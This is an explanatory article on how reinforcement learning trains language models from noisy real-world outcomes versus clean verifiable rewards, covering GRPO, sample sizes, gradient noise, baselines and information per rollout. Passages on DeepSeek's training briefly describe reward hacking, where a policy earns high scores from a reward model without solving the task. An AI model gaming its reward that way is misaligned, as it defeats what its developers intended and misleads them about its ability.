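# Noisy feedback: learning from real-world outcomes compared with clean reinforcement-learning environments

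## What makes feedback noisy, and what makes an environment clean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a score for the result, and changes so that high-scoring actions become more likely. For years, its best-known successes were in games such as Go. AI developers now apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, mostly using mathematics and programming tasks. A computer can check an answer to these tasks within seconds, and the same answer earns the same score every time.

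Real-world feedback is usually noisy, meaning that the score depends partly on things other than the quality of the decision. If a shop raises a price and sales fall, the cause may be the price or a week of rain. Most feedback in pricing, medicine and hiring is like this. Whether a language model can learn such work from its results, or apply what it learned on cleaner tasks, depends on how much information about the quality of a decision is preserved in the update to the model.

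### From a result to an update

The policy is the rule that chooses actions. Here it is a language model, and its actions are tokens, the word fragments it writes one after another. A rollout, also called a trajectory or episode, is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final result. Each rollout receives a number, the reward, and the goal of training is to raise the average reward.

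A reward means little by itself. Sixty points is a triumph on an exam where the policy averages twenty and a disappointment where it averages ninety. Training therefore works with the advantage, which is how much better an action did, or should be expected to do, than the policy's average in that situation. After a batch of rollouts, the training program shifts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour. Tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less so, in proportion to the size of the advantage. This is the policy-gradient update:

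$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right]$$

The left side is the direction to move the parameters $\theta$ to raise the average reward $J$. On the right, $q$ is the prompt, $o$ is the output, which has $|o|$ tokens, and $\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$ is the probability the policy gives to token $o_t$ after the prompt and the earlier output tokens. The gradient of the logarithm is the direction that makes this token more likely. The advantage $A_t$ sets how far to move in that direction, or in the opposite direction if it is negative. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and rollouts.

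*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a formula of this shape for a family of training methods, with a general coefficient in place of $A_t$. When the coefficient is 1 and people write the outputs, the formula describes supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good examples. Learning from results thus differs from imitation in who writes the text and in the weight on each token. Bad feedback does harm through that weight, because a wrong advantage changes the parameters as much as a correct one of the same size.

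Developers had usually trained chatbots with rewards from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the training of a family of open language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a different arrangement. In RLVR, a verifier, typically a short program or a test suite, turns each result into a reward, and no person grades the rollouts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI's account of its reasoning model of that name, describes simple verifiers. For a mathematics problem, the model must put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, and a rule checks whether the answer is correct. For a programming problem, a compiler runs the code against prepared tests. Outputs that keep their reasoning inside the prescribed tags earn a second reward of equal weight. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models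 for these tasks because, in long training runs, a policy tends to find ways to get high scores from such a model without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking.

That leaves the average against which to measure each reward. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard method, trains a second network, the value function, to predict the eventual reward from any point in the text. *DeepSeekMath* names two drawbacks: the second network is about as large as the policy, and since the reward usually arrives only at the last token, accurate predictions for all the earlier tokens are hard to learn. Its alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), drops the value function. The policy answers the same prompt $G$ times, and the advantage of answer $i$ is its reward $r_i$ relative to the group:

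$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

When the only reward comes at the end, every token in the answer receives this same advantage, the decisive step and the idle aside alike. The full method also limits how far one update can go and penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model. (Dividing by the standard deviation introduces a bias of its own.)

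Suppose the policy answers a problem sixteen times, the group size in DeepSeek-R1's training, and four answers are right. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is +3.87. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem provides no learning signal. Because a lone success gets such a large advantage, it is the most valuable answer in the batch if it is really right, but the most harmful if it was wrongly marked right. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the same formula, with the same reward of 1 or 0.

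GRPO relies on the policy being able to face the same situation many times. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run it with far more samples per prompt than other methods, because an answer's advantage is calculated entirely by comparing it with other answers to the same prompt. Attempting one integral sixteen times takes little computing time, but an employer can't fill the same job with sixteen different people at the same time to see who does best.

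### What a clean environment offers

A training environment is clean when the result comes immediately, the same action in the same situation always leads to the same result, the grade is correct, and the policy's own actions produced the result. Mathematics, code and Go nearly meet all four conditions, while pricing, medicine and hiring fail most of them.

| Environment | Wait for a result | Same situation again? | Does the grade fit the aim? | What else moves the result? |
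|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with known answers | Seconds | Yes, at will | Yes, apart from correct answers in an odd format | Nothing |
| Code with tests | Seconds to hours | Yes, at will | As far as the tests reach | Very little |
| Go | One game | Yes, at will | Exactly | The opponent |
| Pricing | Days to months | No, customers and seasons change | Sales yes, lasting profit less so | Rivals, weather, the economy |
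| Medicine | Hours to years | Only with similar patients | Survival yes, quality of life less so | The illness, other care |
| Hiring | Months to years | No | Poorly, often through a manager's opinion | The team, the manager, the market |

The speed of feedback matters because learning can take hundreds of rounds of trying and scoring. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of the model trained by reinforcement learning alone, went through 10,400 updates with 512 rollouts (attempts) in each, or about 5.3 million attempts. Its average score on a single try at AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The system gathered rollouts in rounds of 8,192, enough for sixteen updates, so the run needed about 650 rounds. A firm that judges its prices by quarterly profit gets one round per quarter, so 650 rounds would take it more than 160 years.

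Much shorter delays were already a problem for DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that slow evaluation kept the company from applying large-scale reinforcement learning to software engineering, where the model showed no great improvement over its predecessor. Writing was difficult for a different reason, since no reliable rule can grade an essay. For general requests, the company used reward models that stand in for human preferences, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage, because it found that more steps could lead to reward hacking. Although DeepSeek had good reason to extend reinforcement learning further, it mostly used the method where feedback was clean.

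### Four faults in the feedback

Suppose a policy must choose between two drugs for an infection. Drug A cures 80% of patients like these and drug B cures 60%, so the policy is right to recommend A. One in five patients given A still won't recover, and a learner that sees only the outcome will penalize the recommendation in those cases, even though the policy should make it again given the same information.

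This is outcome noise, where the same action in the same situation brings different results. Suppose the policy tries each drug once, on two similar patients, and is updated towards the drug that did better. In 56% of such pairs, both patients recover or neither does, so there is no update. In 32%, only the patient on A recovers, and the update goes the right way. In the remaining 12%, only the patient on B recovers, and the update favours the worse drug, which means that more than a quarter of all updates go the wrong way. Testing more patients would show which drug is better, but the number needed grows fast as the gap between the drugs narrows.

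Verifier error is a fault in the grading that makes the reward differ from the one the designer intended. Suppose the hospital's software counts every patient who does not return within a month as cured. If a patient who is still ill goes to a different hospital, the policy receives a reward for a failed treatment, which is a false positive. If a cured patient comes back with a broken wrist, the software records a failed treatment, which is a false negative.

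Misattribution can teach a policy the wrong lesson even when the grade is correct. For example, a man on drug B recovers because a nurse noticed a complication early, but the recovery is credited to the drug. If nurses catch complications equally often whatever the drug, this only adds scatter. If they watch patients on B more closely because they trust the drug less, B will look better than it is, however many patients the policy sees. Misattribution also occurs within a single rollout, when only one sentence in a long piece of advice mattered but GRPO rewards all of it.

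Finally, results can arrive late or never. Resistance to the drug may appear two years later, long after the policy was updated. A patient sent home untreated on the policy's recommendation may leave no record, so the most dangerous recommendations can produce the least feedback.

Distinguishing these faults matters because they need different remedies. Repetition reduces outcome noise, but it doesn't correct software that always counts absent patients as cured. If a drug's good results are due to the nurses, repetition makes a learner steadily more confident in the drug.

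### Kind and wicked learning environments

Psychologists have studied the same problem in people, whose intuitions also come from experience of uneven quality. According to *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), Robin Hogarth calls a domain kind if it provides accurate and reliable feedback, and wicked if feedback on performance is absent or biased. His example of a kind domain is weather forecasting. A meteorologist knows a good deal about how weather systems develop, has plenty of current data, and can see by the next evening whether it rained.

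*The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* distinguishes the setting in which people acquire information from the setting in which they apply it. The environment is kind if the two settings match closely and wicked if they do not (abstract quoted in Brooker, 2019, *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*).

A kind environment can therefore still be noisy. Weather involves a lot of chance, so a dry day doesn't make a forecast of a 70% chance of rain wrong. Over several hundred such forecasts, the forecaster can still find out whether it rains about 70% of the time, because she sees every result and the rain gauge's reading doesn't depend on what she predicted. The noise slows her learning but doesn't mislead her. Hiring is wicked in Hogarth's sense even where luck plays a small part, because the firm never learns how the people it turned away would have done. A single profession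 can include both types of task. In medicine, reading a scan is kind when surgery will soon show what was there, while advising patients who never come back is wicked.

The paper's emphasis on two settings, the one where learning happens and the one where it is used, applies directly to RLVR. A set of math problems with a reliable verifier is about as kind as an environment can be for a model that will later do math. If the model will instead set prices, the training feedback is just as accurate, but the training setting may be a poor match for the setting where the model is used.

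### The dispute over ground truth

In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Patel and Sutton debated whether language models learn from results in any serious sense. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, argued that a language model has no ground truth against which to check whether it said the right thing. It learns from text what a person said in a given situation, but gets no sign of whether saying it was a good idea. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so a belief about the right action can be tested. Patel suggested that imitation gives models a useful prior, a stock of reasonable first guesses on which experience can build. Sutton disagreed because a prior is an initial belief about some truth, and he thought that in this case there was no truth for the belief to be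 about.

Patel replied that next-token prediction is a prediction, and that training corrects the model whenever the actual token surprises it. Sutton answered that the next token is an action because it is what the model should say, while a prediction in his sense concerns what the world will do in response. Patel then argued that the models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad surely had the goal of getting problems right. Sutton agreed that they had a goal there, but he distinguished mathematics from the empirical world. He said that working out the consequences of assumptions is computation, much like planning, whereas the consequences of acting in the empirical world have to be learned.

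That concession greatly narrows Sutton's charge. If the right action is whatever earns reward, a verifier supplies ground truth for every task it can grade, and the charge holds only for models that have done nothing except imitate text. A failed test is a real consequence of the code the model wrote, even though it happens inside a computer. Noise doesn't separate real experience from artificial experience either. Almost all outcomes are probabilistic, both for software and for the squirrels that Sutton often cites as learners, and squirrels learn despite the noise.

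Two of Sutton's points are harder to dismiss, and Patel granted both in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, an episode from the following month. RLVR environments are "human furnished playgrounds" for skills that people have chosen in advance, and models learn nothing during the long period when people use them. But Patel still held that reinforcement learning needs a prior learned by imitation. He described imitation as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long, and argued that nobody could have trained a model from scratch to win Olympiad gold by reward alone. The way GRPO computes updates supports him. If a policy fails all sixteen attempts at a problem, every reward is zero and the policy gets no update, so reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds now and then. DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 15.6% on AIME before any reinforcement learning.

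Sutton has since sounded more accommodating on this point. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", although in practice people who favor one have tended to dismiss the other. He is firmer that the real world lacks the known rules of Go or formal mathematics, where people know beforehand what each move does and a program can plan with that knowledge. No one has such rules for how a robot's motors wear or what an investor is thinking, and he calls any simulation "microscopic" next to the world. One interviewer objected that some newer self-driving companies train mostly in simulation and then adjust to the road, apparently with success. Javed, Sutton's former student and co-founder, answered that engineers achieve this by finding where the simulation fails and fixing it by hand. Both can be right,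 since skill learned in simulation can transfer to the real world even if engineers may have to do that work each time.

Neither side of this argument gave numbers, though evidence could decide three of the questions between them. The first is how many more results a learner needs when chance affects them, and which losses from bad grading or misplaced credit no amount of data can repair. The second is how much a model has already learned about noisy results from its training text, since the people who wrote it had dealt with such results and may have described the useful distinctions. The third is how well skills learned where answers are quick and certain transfer to settings where results come late, depend on luck and have many causes.

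## How chance hides the difference between a good and a bad action

Suppose a policy writes renewal reminders for a magazine and can choose between two wordings. The first persuades 50% of subscribers to renew and the second 52%. Trying each wording once gives almost no evidence about which is better. Half the time, both subscribers renew or neither does. When only one renews, that subscriber got the better wording just 52% of the time. If results were deterministic, so that one wording always worked and the other never did, one trial of each would be enough to compare them.

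### How many trials a comparison needs

The number of trials needed depends on how much single results vary and how far apart the two actions' true averages are. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of a single result, which measures its typical distance from the average. If each result is either a success or a failure, $\sigma^2=p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate, so $\sigma^2$ is about 0.25 for both wordings. When each wording gets $n$ trials, good and bad luck partly cancel, and the variance of each average falls to $\sigma^2/n$. Chance affects both averages, so the standard deviation of their difference is $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$.

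The tester must then decide how large an observed difference has to be before believing it. By the usual convention, the test should report a difference between two equally good actions only 5% of the time. Averages over many trials follow a bell curve, and chance alone carries them more than 1.96 standard deviations from the centre 5% of the time, so the threshold is $z_1=1.96$ standard deviations. The tester also wants a good chance, usually 80%, of detecting a difference that does exist. This chance is the power of the test. To reach 80%, the true difference $\Delta$ must lie a further $z_2=0.84$ standard deviations beyond the threshold. Therefore

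$$\Delta=(z_1+z_2)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}\qquad\text{and so}\qquad n\approx\frac{2(z_1+z_2)^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

With $\Delta=0.02$, this is about 9,800 trials of each wording. Because $\Delta$ is squared, halving the difference quadruples the number, so telling 50% from 51% takes about 39,000 trials of each. Comparing the two drugs in the previous section, which cure 80% and 60% of patients, takes only about 80 patients per drug. A large online shop might collect the 19,600 results for both wordings in a day, but a firm that hires 50 people a year would need almost 400 years to collect that many.

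Reinforcement learning changes the policy a little after every batch instead of waiting for a conclusion like this, but these small updates don't reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose the policy takes one step towards a wording whenever only that wording succeeds. After 100 pairs of trials, it will on average be 2 steps closer to the better wording, but with a standard deviation of 7 steps, so it may easily have moved the wrong way. After 9,800 pairs, it will on average be 196 steps closer with a standard deviation of 70, a ratio of 2.8, which is the same as $z_1+z_2$.

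### The signal-to-noise ratio of an update

A language model has billions of parameters, and each batch of rollouts gives an estimate $g$ of the direction in which to move all of them. Another batch from the same policy would give a different estimate. The signal is the length of the average estimate, and the noise is the typical distance of a single estimate from that average:

$$\text{SNR}=\frac{\lVert\mathbb{E}[g]\rVert}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}(g)}}$$

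The expression under the root is the sum of the variances of all the components of $g$. Averaging $n$ independent rollouts leaves the signal unchanged and divides each variance by $n$, so the ratio of signal to noise rises by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. Doubling the ratio takes four times as many rollouts. GRPO's rollouts are not quite independent, because each answer's advantage depends on the rest of its group. However, *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a mild condition under which the variance for a prompt still shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Many papers use the square of this ratio, which grows in proportion to $n$.

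Roberts and Tedrake (2008), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Analysis of Policy Gradient Algorithms*, introduced a squared ratio of this kind while working on the control of mechanical systems. They split each update into a part along the true gradient and a part at right angles to it, and divided the expected squared length of the first by that of the second. Their main example was weight perturbation, a simple method that nudges all $N$ parameters at random, measures how the cost changes, and moves the parameters accordingly. For this method,

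$$\text{SNR}=\frac{\varphi+3}{(N-1)(\varphi+1)},\qquad \varphi=\frac{(C-b)^2+\sigma_v^2}{s^2\lVert\nabla C\rVert^2}$$

Here $C$ is the cost, $b$ is a baseline that the method subtracts from it, $\sigma_v$ is the standard deviation of the noise in measuring the cost, and $s$ is the size of the nudges. With exact measurements and a perfect baseline, $\varphi$ is zero and the ratio is $3/(N-1)$. As measurement noise grows, the ratio falls towards $1/(N-1)$, the value for a random walk unaffected by the cost. This threefold fall understates the loss of learning, because the squared ratio also counts steps backwards along the gradient as signal. In the limit, half of the movement along the gradient goes the wrong way, so the policy learns nothing.

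The formula for $\varphi$ suggests two remedies, a better baseline and larger nudges. The effect of a larger nudge stands out more from the noise, but nudges that are too large no longer measure the slope at the current position. A shop makes the same choice when it tests a price rise of 10% instead of 1%, which increases $\Delta$ in the sample-size formula.

Roberts and Tedrake tried this on a real wing flapping in water. Simulating the fluid could take days, while the wing gave noisy results in real time. The method searched five parameters using nudges of a fixed length and found locally optimal motions in as little as 15 minutes. Real-world feedback was the better source here because trials were quick and the policy was small.

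### Problems that are too hard or too easy

The ratio also varies greatly from one training problem to another. In *SPEED-RL*, Zhang, Arora and colleagues (2025) related it to the pass rate $p$, the share of attempts at a problem that succeed. They proved that with $N$ attempts, the squared ratio (SNR) is at most $4Np(1-p)$ whenever $p$ is below 1/4 or above 3/4. They also used a standard result for smooth objectives, under which one step improves the average reward by at least $\tfrac12\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2(1-1/\text{SNR})$. If the ratio is below 1, this bound is negative and doesn't guarantee any improvement.

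Zhang and colleagues used 24 attempts per problem in their experiments. With that many attempts, the ratio is at most 0.95 for a problem that the policy solves 1% of the time. In 79% of such groups every attempt fails, which leaves nothing to learn from, and in nearly all the others a single success determines the direction of the update. More attempts help but take more compute. The paper estimates that the ratio gained per attempt is at most about $p$, the pass rate, when $p$ is near zero. Most problems in DAPO-17k, a set of mathematics problems, had pass rates near zero for the two models tested.

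The remedy was to make four attempts at each problem, discard the problem if all four succeeded or all four failed, and make 20 more attempts at each remaining problem. Training reached its accuracy targets 3.3 times faster on average, with speedups ranging from 1.1 to 6.1 times. All the benchmarks were mathematical, so the speedups may not hold for noisier tasks. The proof gives only an upper limit on the strength of the signal, so a pass rate near 50% allows a strong signal but doesn't guarantee one.

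Training on prompts that give little signal can harm a model as well as waste time. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts by how much their rewards varied between attempts. The rewards' effect on the model's parameters grew with this variance. The effect of regularization, the parts of the training objective that keep the model close to a reference copy and its outputs varied whatever the task, stayed the same. So when all the attempts at a prompt earn nearly the same reward, the model still changes, but in a direction unrelated to the task. In their experiments, this led to reasoning that looked varied but no longer depended on the question. Leaving out the prompts with low reward variance improved performance in planning, mathematics, web navigation and code.

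This filter works in a clean environment because rewards for the same prompt vary only if some attempts were better than others, but in a noisy environment they also vary by chance. Wang and colleagues count the environment's randomness as noise in the update, and this noise differs from prompt to prompt, as the signal does. A problem may have a 50% pass rate because the policy has half mastered it or because the outcome is random, and the reward variance is the same in both cases.

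### Noise near the best policy

Even on a single task, the noise changes as the policy improves. Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, studied REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, without a baseline. For simple control tasks, such as pushing an object along a line and stopping it at a target, they calculated the exact noise-to-signal ratio, which is the variance of the gradient estimate divided by the squared length of the true gradient. The ratio typically rose as the policy approached the best one, and in some cases it grew without limit.

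The noise-to-signal ratio rises as a policy nears its best performance, partly because the slope of expected reward flattens there, which leaves less signal. The policy also settles on nearly the same action each time, so there is little variation to show what a different action would have done. In a one-step task, once the starting positions vary much more than the policy's actions, the ratio grows roughly as the variance of the starting positions divided by the variance of the actions. It can also grow exponentially with the number of steps if the policy fails to keep the system stable.

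In one of Han and Yang's experiments, a policy that was already close to the best collapsed after a single bad update. Larger batches postponed the collapse and using the exact gradient prevented it, so the cause was noise in the gradient estimate. The systems were deterministic, and all the noise came from the varying starting positions and the policy's own random choices. Noise in the outcomes would add to this. Han and Yang studied control problems, so their figures don't apply to language models, but the last few points of improvement are likely to take a lot of data for any learner that has to detect ever smaller differences.

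### Running the same situation twice

A simulator can save a situation, try action A, restore the situation and try action B. It can also use the same random draws both times, so that both actions meet the same weather or the same customer mood. The variance of the difference between the two rewards is then

$$\operatorname{Var}(R_A-R_B)=\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\operatorname{Cov}(R_A,R_B)=2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

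where $\rho$ is the correlation between the rewards and the last form assumes that both have standard deviation $\sigma$. With independent trials, $\rho$ is zero. If $\rho$ is 0.9, the comparison needs a tenth as many trials.

In a simple model, every subscriber has a hidden reluctance between 0 and 100, and renews if it is below 50 after the first wording or below 52 after the second. A simulator can send both wordings to the same subscriber. The results will agree 98% of the time, and every disagreement will favour the second wording. About 385 such pairs would give the same 80% power as 9,800 separate trials of each wording. A real magazine can see each subscriber's decision after only one wording, so it never learns what the same person would have done with the other.

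In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) gave competing systems in an economic simulation the same random seeds. This revealed differences that had been inconclusive with the same number of independent runs. Pairing reduces variance only if the systems' results tend to rise and fall together. If the results are negatively correlated, pairing makes the comparison noisier.

When a language model is trained this way, a clearer comparison of rewards need not produce a clearer gradient. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, defines the luck share as the fraction of reward variance that comes from the environment's random draws. If the luck share is 75%, independent rollouts need four times as many comparisons as paired ones to measure a reward difference equally well. But Sakib also constructed an example in which pairing cuts the variance of reward differences by 9% but more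 than doubles the variance of the gradient. The grader in this example sometimes marks a success as a failure. With paired draws, when it makes this error, it makes it for every success in the group, so the group produces no update. Independent errors would have left most of the group correctly graded.

Sakib then trained a model with two billion parameters to handle customer requests in a simulated office where the software tools often failed. With pairing, where all the rollouts in a group met the same failures, the final success rate was 5.1 percentage points higher on average, and it was higher in all three repetitions. The difference did not meet Sakib's preregistered criterion for better learning. When the noise came from the grader, pairing made no clear difference to learning. Three repetitions are too few to show whether pairing improves learning, but the gradient's variance did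 fall in every measurement Sakib took from the trained models.

*Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (2026) shows how much of an apparent difference between actions can be luck in *Craftax*, a survival video game. A program copied the game at a decision and let the same trained agent play on from each copy. When the copies shared the game's random draws, about 69% of the spread in their results disappeared. The first action explained only 3.1% of the variance. Choosing among copies with independent draws raised the agent's score from 32.1 to 36.0, but with shared draws the score was 31.5. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from picking a lucky copy, which is impossible outside a simulator.

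Even where attempts can be repeated, making more attempts at each problem means covering fewer problems if the total number of rollouts is fixed. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) describes a test of this on a model with seven billion parameters. Using the same number of rollouts on fewer prompts increased the variance of the gradient, most of all when the prompts differed widely.

Some real-world tasks can be reset. A robot can put a cup back on the table and try again under almost the same conditions. *Sample Complexity of Estimating the Policy Gradient* (2019) describes grasping, walking and driving as mostly deterministic, with small disturbances from wind, friction or slipping. In medicine and hiring, there is no reset, so a learner has to compare results across situations that were never the same.

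### What a baseline removes

Comparing different situations is easier if the learner first allows for how hard each one was. The reward for action $a$ in situation $x$ has three parts:

$$R=V(x)+A(x,a)+\varepsilon$$

$V(x)$ is the policy's average reward in that situation, $A(x,a)$ is the advantage of the action, and $\varepsilon$ is luck. A baseline is an estimate of $V(x)$ that the training program subtracts from the reward. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, explain that this doesn't bias the gradient as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action. The probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1, so raising some means lowering others:

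$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

Subtracting the same number from every action's reward does not change the average update, but it can greatly reduce the variation around that average.

Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a mild infection, from which 95% recover, and half have a severe one, from which 45% recover. Without a baseline, the policy gets credit whenever the next patient is a mild case. The difference between mild and severe cases accounts for 0.0625 of the total variance of 0.21, or about 30%. A perfect baseline for severity removes only this 30%. Better information about the patients would remove more, but no baseline can remove luck that nobody could have predicted before the treatment. In mathematics, by contrast, $\varepsilon$ is zero for any given answer, so a perfect baseline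 leaves only differences between answers, many of which, such as an irrelevant remark in the reasoning, had no effect on the result.

Baselines help most when there are few trials. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares one training method with and without a baseline. The reduction in gradient variance mattered most with few rollouts per prompt, and its benefit shrank as the number of rollouts grew. But a good baseline also needs data. GRPO uses the average reward of a group of attempts at the same problem as its baseline. With eight attempts and a 50% pass rate, that average has a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points.

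Xu and Ding replaced GRPO's group of attempts with a running estimate of each prompt's pass rate, in which older results count for less as the policy changes. Across five difficult mathematics benchmarks, an eight-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average than with GRPO. The method suits real-world feedback better than GRPO in one way, because it needs only one attempt at a prompt at a time. But it keeps a separate estimate for each prompt, so the same prompt must come back later. For a patient who comes only once, the baseline has to be predicted from other patients, as with the value function in PPO, and the prediction may be wrong. Han and Yang found that an exact baseline can keep the noise from exploding near the best policy in their linear systems, but an approximate one may not.

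### The cost of exploration

Running this many trials has a downside when they involve real people. A test with 9,800 trials of each wording sends the weaker reminder to 9,800 subscribers, and the magazine loses about 196 renewals. A learner could lose fewer by using the stronger-looking wording more often as evidence builds up, but it has to keep trying the other one sometimes. Bad luck may have made a good action look poor, and the learner can only discover this by trying it again.

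In 1985, the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a limit on how cheap this checking can be. It applies to any learner that does well in the long run whatever the true success rates are, which rules out one that simply bets on the right action from the start. Over $T$ trials, as $T$ becomes very large, such a learner must try the worse action at least about

$$\frac{\ln T}{\operatorname{KL}(p_{\text{worse}},p_{\text{best}})}$$

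times. $\operatorname{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how easily the results of the worse action can be told apart from those of the best one. It is about 0.0008 for success rates of 50% and 52%, so in the long run each tenfold increase in the number of reminders requires about 2,900 more trials of the weaker wording, at a cost of about 58 renewals. For the drugs that cure 60% and 80%, $\operatorname{KL}$ is about 0.1, and a tenfold increase in patients requires only about 22 more trials of the worse drug, or between four and five lost cures.

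When the average rewards of two actions are closer together, each mistake loses less reward, but the total loss is larger because the learner makes many more mistakes before it can be sure which action is better. If results were deterministic, one trial of each action would be enough to tell. The extra trials take only computing time in a simulator, but in a hospital each one means giving a patient the treatment that currently looks worse.

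## How much one outcome can teach

When chance plays a large part, a single result is weak evidence about which action is better. Information theory measures the strength of this evidence in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An event with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a rare event carries more than a common one. Several writers have used this measure to argue that reinforcement learning gives a language model very little to learn from, even when the feedback is clean.

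### The bits in a pass or a fail

Suppose a policy passes a task with probability $p$. A pass carries $-\log_2 p$ bits and a fail carries $-\log_2(1-p)$ bits. Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average, called the entropy:

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

At a pass rate of 50%, each rollout carries one bit, the highest average possible for a pass-or-fail reward. At a pass rate of 1%, a pass carries 6.6 bits, but 99 in 100 rollouts fail and carry only 0.014 bits each, so the average is 0.08 bits per rollout.

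Pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, offers far more. The model predicts the next token of a text, then sees the actual one, so it gets feedback on every token. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much it can learn from each one in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). At the start, the most it can learn is about 16 bits, the amount needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. This drops to about 11 bits once the model knows how common each token is, and is about 3 for most of pretraining, because the preceding text makes the next token fairly predictable.

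The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives two reasons why reinforcement learning yields less information than supervised learning for the same computing time. A rollout may take tens of thousands of tokens to produce one reward, so the learner gets few samples. Each sample also carries little information, even if the answer is only one token long. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens learns 16.6 bits when it sees the right token. If it instead guesses at random and learns only whether the guess was right, it gets about 0.00018 bits on average, roughly 1/90,000 as much. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post, reports a gap of this kind in 60 small training runs in which models memorised a random number.

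Patel compares $-\log_2 p$ for supervised learning with $H(p)$ for reinforcement learning. When the pass rate $p$ exceeds 50%, this makes a verdict look more informative than the answer itself, which can't be right because anyone who knows the answer can work out the verdict. Suppose a model assigns three answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Seeing the right answer provides 1.49 bits on average, while picking an answer in those proportions and learning whether it was right provides 0.91. With only two possible answers the amounts are equal, because ruling out one leaves the other. Correcting the comparison strengthens Patel's case, although the gap is small for a model that already does well.

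### Long tasks

Longer rollouts yield fewer bits per token. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each AIME problem, so Ord puts the yield for reasoning models of that generation at less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For longer tasks, he used tests by the AI evaluation organisation METR, in which OpenAI's o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. The model read and wrote about 16 million tokens per task, and Ord guesses that it wrote about one million of them. Training on such tasks with a pass-or-fail reward would yield at most one bit per million tokens, roughly a millionth of the yield of pretraining.

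Ord notes that these figures are upper limits and that a learner may gain far less. A reward that gives partial credit can carry more than one bit, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. He also accepts that some bits are more valuable than others. Whether the model completed its task nearly always matters, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board hardly ever does.

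### How much the parameters have to store

The same count leads to a prediction that researchers can test. If reinforcement learning supplies few bits, a model should need only a small number of adjustable parameters to store what it learns. John Schulman tested this in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 article from an AI company. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the model and trains a small addition to each of its matrices:

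$$W'=W+\gamma BA$$

$W$ is the original matrix, $\gamma$ is a scaling constant, and $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices with far fewer entries than $W$. Their width is called the rank, and the smallest possible rank is 1.

In one experiment, Schulman trained a model with eight billion parameters on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, that is about 320,000 bits. The rank-1 addition has about three million parameters, so it should have ample room for this information, and it learned as well as a fully trained model. But in supervised learning, small additions fell behind once the dataset held more information than they could store.

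Schulman also gives a short proof. The update from one rollout is $G=S\cdot\text{Adv}$, where $\text{Adv}$ is the advantage and $S$ is the gradient of the log-probability of the text. The policy wrote the text before anyone graded it, so given the training history, $S$ contains no new information about the reward function $R$. Only the advantage does. Processing data can't add information to it, so

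$$I(G;R\mid\text{history})\le I(\text{Adv};R\mid S,\text{history})\le H(\text{Adv})$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits one quantity provides about another. An update may change billions of parameters, but a single number, the advantage, determines how strongly and in which direction. If the advantage can take only $B$ distinguishable values, the update contains at most $\log_2 B$ bits about the reward function.

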